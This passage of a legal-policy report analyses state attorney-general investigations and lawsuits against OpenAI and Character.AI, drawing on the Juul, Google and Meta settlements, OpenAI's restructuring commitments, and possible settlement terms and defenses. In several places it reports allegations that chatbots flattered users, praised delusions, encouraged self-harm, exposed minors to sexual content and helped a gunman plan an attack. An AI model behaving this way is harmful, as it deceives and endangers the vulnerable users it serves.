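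New York, which had sued Juul on its own in November 2019, settled with the company in April 2023 alongside California, Colorado, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Mexico and the District of Columbia. On 2020 census figures, this group's total comes to about $5.20 per resident, compared with $2.70 for the group that reached an agreement in 2022. Massachusetts and Tennessee each have about seven million people, but Massachusetts received $41.7 million, according to The Washington Times (2023), while Tennessee had expected about $13 million, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti, 34 States Reach $438.5 Million Agreement With JUUL Labs* (2022).

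The second group also won stricter terms. Juul had to test whether shops checked customers' ages, for at least four years in California compared with two in New Jersey. It agreed to pay up to $5 million for a public archive of its internal documents. Five former directors and executives had to follow the marketing restrictions in any nicotine business they controlled, according to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $462 Million from JUUL* (2023).

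Waiting doesn't fully explain the better result, because New York had also spent more than three years in litigation, which costs money and produces evidence. Waiting was also risky. Juul's finances were so weak that the first group negotiated a separate letter about what would happen if it went bankrupt. If Juul had failed that winter, states without a settlement would have been competing with its other creditors. OpenAI is a much larger company, so the states investigating it have less reason to hurry.

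#### How early settlers protect themselves

States that settle early often ask for a parity clause, which entitles them to any better terms the company later gives another state. The first Juul group's clause covered conduct but not money, so those states could ask for the stricter marketing rules that New York won but not its higher payments.

The second group's clause covered both, so if Juul offered a later holdout a better deal, it might have to pay seven other states more as well. However, the clause didn't apply to deals Juul made shortly before a trial or after one had begun. Minnesota took Juul and its largest investor, Altria, to trial in 2023 and settled with both for $60.5 million, or more than $10 per resident.

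A state can also obtain a large sum by leaving the group. In 2025, Texas obtained $1.375 billion from Google over data privacy (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026, *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers*), more than three times what 40 states had shared in 2022. The comparison somewhat overstates Texas's advantage, because its claims also covered private browsing and biometric data, but OpenAI can expect other large states to have noticed the figure.

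### No known state settlement with a chatbot company

As of early December 2026, no state was known to have settled with a chatbot company over harm to users. Kentucky filed the first state lawsuit over such harm in January, against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle lawsuits by families whose children had died or suffered psychological harm. Those were private cases, so they didn't resolve any state's claims.

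The Meta settlement of August 2026 is probably the best guide to what the states would want from OpenAI. It covers 52 attorneys general, according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026). On the day the settlement became public, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern". New York and Colorado, the two states reported to be leading the June investigation, both signed the joint motion, so they had just finished negotiating over teenagers, compulsive use and age checks.

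Meta accepted default daily limits and nighttime blocks for teenagers, stronger age checks, more tools for parents, and payments to the states. The two sides had negotiated for more than two years and agreed only after the trial started. According to the motion, technical experts took part in the talks, and the states would need them at least as much in talks about ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

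OpenAI already has an agreement with two attorneys general, but not under consumer law. It began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, objected, and in 2025 OpenAI changed the plan. In October that year, both agreed not to oppose the new version in return for commitments from OpenAI.

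These are the main commitments on safety and oversight in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
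- The committee's chair cannot sit on the corporation's board, and within a year a second nonprofit director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before a change of control or a change to the corporation's mission.
- Senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the corporation must publish a yearly report on its mission.

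The memorandum contains only one sentence about protecting users, in which OpenAI agrees to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". The sentence doesn't name the measures or set a standard for them, so Bonta would struggle to prove a breach. Other commitments, such as the one to give 21 days' notice, are easier to check.

#### Why only two states could ask

California and Delaware used their power over charities. Bonta relied on a state law that makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits operating in California. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

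Both states had leverage because OpenAI wanted to complete a transaction they could challenge, so neither had to show that it had misled or harmed a customer. Delay would also have been expensive, since half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, depended partly on the restructuring. New York and Colorado can't easily copy this approach in a consumer investigation because OpenAI isn't seeking their approval for anything.

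The memorandum doesn't protect OpenAI from them either. It contains no release of claims, and both sides reserved their rights in any other case. Bonta could therefore sue in November 2026 without first canceling the memorandum. Disputes about the memorandum go to the San Francisco Superior Court. It specifies no remedy for a breach, and the restructuring would be hard to undo after investors had put in billions of dollars.

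#### Whether the commitments have worked

Critics doubted the commitments from the start. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never been known to impose its values on the business. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI hadn't answered questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

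Some evidence now supports each side. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee formally asked twice for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring. That weakens Weissman's point, though Kolter didn't say in his testimony how long the delays were or what caused them. The group also reported in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, that OpenAI hadn't yet named the second nonprofit-only director. It found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, and it couldn't tell whether anyone had told the committee about the testing failures that preceded the July incident.

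A power to halt releases has little effect if the people who hold it work part-time and depend on the company for information. If the states in the June group want a similar safeguard for ChatGPT's users, they would need to specify who reports to whom and how quickly.

### The pressure of a planned share sale

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, on 8 June 2026. Confidential filing allows staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, to review a draft before the public can see it. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors.

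The Next Web is probably right that OpenAI would, in practice, have to disclose the multistate investigation in its prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers, though the rules don't directly require it. A prospectus must describe important legal proceedings, including any the company knows a government authority is contemplating, but an investigation may not have reached that stage. In a 2012 case about Goldman Sachs, a federal judge in New York held that a similar rule didn't require the bank to report that SEC staff were planning to recommend charges.

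OpenAI must describe the main risks to its business in the filing and include any facts needed to keep that description from being misleading. It couldn't safely write that states "may" investigate ChatGPT when a group of them already had. People who buy the shares can sue over an important omission, so the company's lawyers will probably prefer to disclose too much.

As far as is publicly known, OpenAI hadn't published a prospectus by early December. Press reports cited by Not For Private Gain in September put the share sale in 2027 or sooner. The prospectus might disclose how many states are in the June group, or it might describe the investigation in only one vague sentence.

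In May, before OpenAI filed for its public offering, Montana's Austin Knudsen and nine other attorneys general asked the SEC to examine the company's filings carefully, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were concerned about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, and warned that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of the shares. The SEC can require clearer disclosure, but it doesn't decide whether ChatGPT has harmed anyone.

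#### Does the sale favor the states?

Investors dislike a liability that nobody can estimate, and a settlement would let OpenAI tell them exactly what it owes and when. The company therefore has a reason to settle before it sells shares. The states know this and can ask for more.

But this pressure has limits. Ten states had sued OpenAI by early December, and a deal with the June group wouldn't end lawsuits by states outside it. The prospectus would still need a long section on legal risks. A payment the size of Google's would be less than 0.05% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, so investors may care more about changes to the product than about the money.

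A settlement before a 2027 sale would also have to be unusually quick. The June investigation would end in mid-2028 if it took as long as the first Juul case, and in 2030 if it took as long as the Google case. To settle sooner, the attorneys general might have to accept OpenAI's existing safeguards instead of waiting for its internal documents.

### Terms that could suit ChatGPT

No draft settlement between OpenAI and the June group is public. The terms below are inferences from other settlements, OpenAI's existing practices, and the subjects the subpoena reportedly covers.

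| Possible term | Closest precedent | Why OpenAI might accept | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger age checks | Meta's settlement | It already estimates users' ages | Mistakes, and more personal data from adults |
| Time limits for teenagers | Meta's daily limits and night blocks | It could apply them only to accounts it treats as minors' | A block could cut off someone who needs help at night |
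| Sycophancy tests before a release | OpenAI's promises of May 2025 | It has already said it would do this | Agreeing on a test and a passing score |
| Limits on advertising | Juul's ban on marketing to young people | It already says it bans ads aimed at children | Defining an ad inside a conversation |
| Clearer notices about data and errors | Google's location notices | They cost little | People ignore notices |
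| Outside audits | Juul's shop checks | Auditors could sign confidentiality agreements | Access to models and private conversations |

Age checks and advertising limits seem the most likely settlement terms, because the states have won similar terms before and OpenAI would have to change relatively little. The Juul judgments, for example, allowed ads only in media where at least 85% of the audience was 21 or older. OpenAI could follow an equivalent rule when it buys ads. Ads inside ChatGPT would need a different rule, perhaps a ban on showing them to any account that OpenAI's software classifies as a minor's.

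A term on sycophancy would be harder to write. A judge couldn't easily enforce an order that ChatGPT "shall not flatter users", because reasonable people disagree about when encouragement becomes flattery. The states would do better to require OpenAI to run specified tests, record the results and name the person who approved each release. They could then check compliance without arguing about individual answers. But OpenAI might pass every test and still release a model that misleads people in a way nobody had thought to test.

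Outside audits could reduce that risk. In a simple version modeled on Juul's shop checks, testers would pose as 13-year-olds or as people in a mental health crisis and report to the states every six months on how ChatGPT responded. They wouldn't need access to OpenAI's code or to real users' conversations. The states would learn more from an audit of training methods, but OpenAI would resist it much harder. Juul hired and paid the people who checked the shops, and the states might want more independent auditors for ChatGPT.

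The states would also have to write terms that cover any model OpenAI offers to consumers, because a clause that names a specific model would soon be useless. Most of Juul's conduct terms in New Jersey last six years, while OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o less than two years after the model's release.

The rules in Juul's settlements applied only within each state's borders, which works for billboards and shops. OpenAI could also apply age checks or advertising rules state by state, but it would have little reason to train a separate version of ChatGPT for New York. A settlement term about training or testing would therefore probably affect users everywhere, including those in states that refused to sign.

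## What happens if the states sue

A state that can't get acceptable terms can sue OpenAI. The ten states that had sued by early December 2026 all did so in their own courts. New York and Colorado were not known to be among them, so they could still choose between a joint federal case, like the one many states brought against Meta, and separate cases.

### One federal case or several state cases

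Federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states, but the Supreme Court has long held that a state isn't a citizen for this purpose. A group of states therefore needs at least one claim under federal law to sue in federal court. The states that sued Meta used the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and added claims under their own consumer laws that arose from the same facts.

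This approach would be harder to use against OpenAI. Its terms bar children under 13, the only ones COPPA protects, so the states would first have to show that the law applied to ChatGPT. They would have no obvious federal claim over ChatGPT flattering adults. And if the Federal Trade Commission sued OpenAI under COPPA first, the states couldn't sue over the same violations while that case was pending.

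A state can bring any claim its law allows in its own courts, including public nuisance, which both California and Florida have alleged against OpenAI. A company can try to move such a case to federal court, but it needs a federal issue to do so. The Supreme Court held in *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014) that a state's own suit to recover money for its residents isn't a "mass action", a type of group case that companies can move without a federal issue.

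A state that sues alone can get to trial faster than a group. A panel of federal judges can send similar cases from around the country to one judge, who manages the evidence and early rulings for all of them. The states' case against Meta went to a judge who was also handling claims by families, school districts and Native American tribes, 3,137 cases in all, according to *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026). New Mexico sued Meta alone about six weeks after the group did and had a verdict almost five months before the group's trial opened. But Tennessee, which had also sued alone in 2023, didn't reach trial until July 2026.

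The choice of court also affects who decides the case. Eight jurors heard the states' federal case against Meta, but only to advise the judge, who would make the final ruling. In New Mexico, juries decided whether Meta had broken the state's consumer law. California's supreme court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury under the state's two main consumer laws, even when the state seeks penalties. In New York, a judge tried the civil fraud case against Donald Trump without a jury.

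In a joint case, the states have to agree on a complaint, a trial plan and who questions the witnesses, and a bad ruling can hurt all of them at once. If they sue separately, a loss binds only the state that lost. A win may help the other states, because some courts won't let a company dispute a fact it has already fully litigated and lost elsewhere. OpenAI would have to win many cases to be safe, but dozens of separate trials would be expensive, which would be hard on smaller states.

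| | Joint federal case | Separate state cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | At least one federal claim, plus each state's consumer law | Any claim that the state's law allows |
| Jury | Only an advisory one in the Meta case | Depends on the state |
| Speed | May have to wait for related private cases | Varies widely |
| Control | States share a complaint and trial plan | Each attorney general decides |
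| Effect of a loss | Can hurt every state in the case | Binds only the state that sued |

### What a judge can order

Only a court can make OpenAI change ChatGPT against its will. After a trial, a judge can ban a practice, require a safeguard, or appoint someone to monitor the company. According to Bansal, the states that tried the Meta case were expected to ask for age restrictions, an end to endless scrolling, and the deletion of algorithms built on children's data. A similar deletion order against OpenAI could require it to stop using a model, since engineers can't easily remove one group's data from a trained model.

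Before trial, a state can ask for a temporary injunction to stop a practice while the case continues. The state normally has to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that money couldn't repair later.

Suing also gives the states better access to evidence. They can question former employees who live elsewhere, using procedures that federal courts and most states provide for lawsuits, and they can call executives to testify in public. EPIC notes that the states built much of their case against Meta on internal research and messages obtained through discovery.

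A lawsuit would give OpenAI the same rights to demand evidence as the states. An attorney general who is only investigating doesn't have to open the state's files to the company. In the states' case against Meta, a magistrate judge ruled in 2024 that the states had to search the records of their own agencies, which might show what else officials thought was harming teenagers.

### How the states' case against Meta went

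The joint case against Meta began much as the OpenAI investigation did. In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. That November, a bipartisan group of states opened an investigation (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026). California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led it.

The states investigating Meta split when they sued. In October 2023, 33 states filed one complaint in federal court in California, Meta's home state. Nine other attorneys general sued separately the same day, including four leaders of the investigation (Florida, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Vermont). If New York and Colorado decide to sue OpenAI, even a committed member of their group may prefer to file in its own state.

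In October 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers mostly denied Meta's request to dismiss the joint case, though she held that Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's posts, limited some of the claims. The states could still pursue claims that Meta had misled the public and collected children's data illegally. This account of the ruling comes from pq-cybarg's *Meta / Facebook / Instagram*, an anonymous compilation and therefore a weak source.

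By the time of the trial, 29 states remained in the joint case. Trying all their consumer claims at once would have been unwieldy, so the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first. The same trial was also to decide the COPPA claims of all 29 states. It opened on 18 August 2026, and Bansal expected it to last six to eight weeks. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts called unlikely or even impossible, according to Newsday's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

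The two sides settled on 26 August, the day after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, began testifying and before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to appear. Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the details and approved the deal that day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. EPIC points out that Meta will owe about 30% of that only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching restrictions. If they do, the limits on teenagers would also tighten, with the default daily limit falling from two hours to one. States could use a similar clause with OpenAI, which has complained that they should regulate the whole industry instead of one company.

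The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists two other terms that would suit a chatbot company. Meta must not mislead the public about its safety features, and it must give wide access to its information to an independent auditor, who can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. This audit arrangement is a much closer model for audits of ChatGPT than the shop checks in the Juul settlements.

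The states didn't get everything they wanted from the Meta settlement. California's summary doesn't mention ending endless scrolling or deleting algorithms, though teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized. Calvert (2026) observes in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that both sides give something up in any voluntary settlement. At trial, the states might have won more, or they might have lost and faced years of appeals.

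Meta's settlement also covered states that had sued alone or not at all, for a total of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. A separate agreement with Texas brought Meta's potential payments to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Florida and New Mexico stayed out. *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the settlement a "weak payoff attempt".

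### What New Mexico won alone

New Mexico has taken Meta to trial twice in state court and won both times. Meta has said it will appeal the first result, and New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says the company has signaled that it will appeal the second.

| Case | Decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Jury verdict in March 2026; judge's order in August | $375 million, then $567 million |
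| Privacy and content on Facebook | Jury verdict in September 2026; judge's order in October | $25 billion |

In the first case, the jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe Facebook and Instagram were and exposed young users to sexual exploitation and psychological harm, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The jury set the $375 million penalty. After the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm, including $420 million for treatment services for young people.

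Biedscheid also ordered changes to the platforms. Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) lists better age checks, a cap on hours of use for people under 17, and limits on how Meta's chatbots interact with children. Torrez told Fortune (2026) that the national settlement was weaker than this order because it lacked a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. He has an interest in praising his own result, but that ban is the part of the case closest to a dispute about ChatGPT.

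Based on 2020 census figures, the first case is worth about $445 per New Mexico resident, while California will receive between $38 and $53 per resident from the national settlement. The comparison slightly overstates New Mexico's advantage, because the state hasn't received its money yet and could lose some or all of it on appeal.

The second case produced a far larger award. A jury found nearly 43.9 million violations, which at the maximum of $5,000 each would have meant a penalty of about $219.5 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty at $25 billion on 21 October, or about $570 per violation. Meta had asked for no more than $3.45 billion. Interest adds 15% a year while Meta appeals, and Torrez expects the appeal to take three or four years. Mathew had not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor the state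 wanted.

Forty-six other states and two territories had settled their cases against Meta that summer for a total of $459 million, less than 2% of what the judge awarded New Mexico. A state offered a modest share of a joint settlement with OpenAI now has a reason to refuse. A court could still reduce the New Mexico award, which Meta argues is an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

Mathew relied on 26 deceptive statements made over more than 11 years, many by Zuckerberg and the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg. He found that Facebook kept making promises after its own employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also often talks publicly about safety. A state could compare his remarks with the warnings and test results in OpenAI's files, and would not need to find a false claim in an advertisement.

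### Florida's case against OpenAI and Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, eleven days before New York served its subpoena. The state brought ten counts under consumer-protection and related law and seeks to hold Altman personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). It accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. It also wants a court to declare Altman and ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

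Under the usual approach to consumer law, a state that wants to hold an executive liable for a company's deception must show that the executive took part in it, or had the power to stop it and knew or should have known about it. Altman clearly had power over OpenAI. Florida will find it harder to prove what he knew about particular risks.

OpenAI first responded to Florida's lawsuit by moving it to federal court, away from a state jury, but a federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). The dispute over which court should hear the case apparently concerned COPPA, which Florida cites in support of its state-law claims. It took up most of the summer and settled nothing about ChatGPT. OpenAI may try the same tactic against the eight states that sued in October.

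On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction. He wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT while the case continues, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* adds that the request covers Altman as well as the company. As far as is publicly known, the court had not ruled by early December.

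The two halves of the request face different problems. OpenAI develops its models mostly in California, and the U.S. Supreme Court said in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states. Florida could answer that its residents use models built elsewhere, but a judge might prefer to regulate what OpenAI offers in Florida. An order keeping minors off ChatGPT could apply only within the state, but it would raise a free-speech problem because it would also cut teenagers off from a great deal of harmless information.

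Florida is also investigating whether to bring criminal charges, according to Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*.

### Kentucky's case against a bankrupt company

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of marketing its chatbots as safe for children while the chatbots exposed young users to sexual material and encouraged self-harm. Like Florida, Kentucky relies on its general consumer law, so a ruling on whether that law covers a chatbot's conversations would have interested every state investigating OpenAI.

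Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. A bankruptcy filing normally freezes lawsuits against a company, but federal law makes an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky can therefore continue its lawsuit, ask for an injunction, and have a judge set a penalty. To collect that penalty, it has to file a claim in bankruptcy court with the company's other creditors rather than seize money, and in a liquidation, penalties rank behind ordinary debts.

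Kentucky may have little left to collect. In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. A buyer in a bankruptcy sale usually takes the business free of old claims, so Kentucky might win an order against a company that no longer runs a chatbot. The state could still sue the new owner over anything that happens after the sale. Other states have also taken part in the bankruptcy, where 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

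OpenAI does not face a comparable danger. The case matters more for smaller chatbot companies, which may run out of money before a state finishes a years-long investigation.

### OpenAI's main defenses

OpenAI has already raised some of its defenses in private lawsuits, but no appeals court is known to have decided how the most important ones apply to a chatbot.

#### Is a chatbot's answer someone else's content?

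Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service isn't treated as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating the information. Section 230 usually protects Facebook when a user posts a lie, because the user wrote it.

ChatGPT generates its own answers, so OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for creating them. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 wouldn't protect AI-generated text. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said the same. Their views don't bind a judge, but they match the law's wording fairly well.

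OpenAI could argue that its models learned from other people's text and that users' prompts shape every answer. That argument would be strongest when ChatGPT quotes a web page or repeats a user's own words, and much weaker when it praises a user's delusion in a sentence nobody had written before.

The states can avoid part of the dispute over Section 230 by choosing their claims carefully. In the Meta case, they concentrated on the design of the apps and the company's own statements, because Section 230 doesn't protect a company's false advertising and protects only some of what it builds. OpenAI's promises about testing and age checks are also its own statements, so the states could challenge them without settling who is responsible for ChatGPT's answers.

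#### Free speech

OpenAI can also argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes. That argument is difficult to combine with a Section 230 defense, because if the answers are OpenAI's speech, they are hard to describe as somebody else's content. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning against TikTok in 2024, holding that the app's recommendations were its own expression and so fell outside Section 230.

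In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered the free-speech argument in a lawsuit against Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. She said she wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the case continue. The parties settled before a higher court could review the question.

The argument has come up again in lawsuits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December, no ruling on that point was known.

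Older cases about books help OpenAI somewhat. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable for the errors. A user who follows bad medical advice from ChatGPT is in a similar position. But Putnam hadn't written the book, and every reader of a book gets the same advice. ChatGPT responds to one person's symptoms and worries, which is closer to a consultation.

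Free speech protections would restrict a judge's choice of remedy more than they would hinder a claim about misleading marketing. An order that OpenAI stop claiming ChatGPT is safe would be easy to defend, but an order that ChatGPT not discuss certain subjects with adults would not. Florida's request to exclude minors would have to overcome *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children.

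#### Did ChatGPT cause the harm?

According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argues in the Florida State University cases that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal misuses factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one. In a California lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the company has said that the boy misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

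These arguments are more useful against a family than against a state. A family has to connect ChatGPT to a particular death, while a state seeking penalties for deception generally doesn't have to prove any injury. Most consumer laws also cover services, so it matters little whether ChatGPT is a product. Meta made a similar causation argument in New Mexico, saying the state had never shown that any resident saw, relied on or suffered from its statements. Hendricks reports both that argument and the judge's $25 billion order, so the argument didn't persuade the judge to keep the penalty near Meta's figure.

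Causation becomes a serious obstacle when a state asks for more than penalties. To recover money for treatment, or to prove that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, a state has to link ChatGPT to harm across a population. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing of a lawful product. New Mexico's $567 million order reached the opposite result, so the outcome may depend heavily on the state.

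Statistics about distressed users don't establish that ChatGPT caused their distress, because people who are already unhappy may turn to it for comfort. OpenAI's own experiments would be better evidence. If the company had randomly assigned people to different models in its small pre-release tests and recorded more signs of crisis among those using the more flattering one, a state could make a strong argument that the model was responsible.

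#### Can federal law block these cases?

Under preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers burdensome. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some broadband funding.

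The order can't cancel a state law; only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can. The task force can sue a state, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. General consumer-protection laws are poor targets because they don't mention AI. New York's and California's companion-chatbot laws are more vulnerable to a challenge, although the order's proposals for federal legislation would leave state child-safety rules in place.

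The order also told the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when its own ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The statement doesn't bind judges. It would also do little to help OpenAI in a case about sycophancy, because the states would argue that ChatGPT's answers weren't truthful.

COPPA's preemption clause bars states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with the statute. In *Jones v. Google* (2022), a federal appeals court held that state-law claims over the same conduct COPPA forbids are not inconsistent with the statute. Florida can cite that ruling, though its courts don't have to follow it.

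Congress could settle the matter. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. An earlier compromise would have spared laws against unfair and deceptive practices, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a phrase OpenAI's lawyers could have spent years disputing. As far as is publicly known, Congress had passed no law blocking state consumer-protection cases against AI companies by early December 2026.
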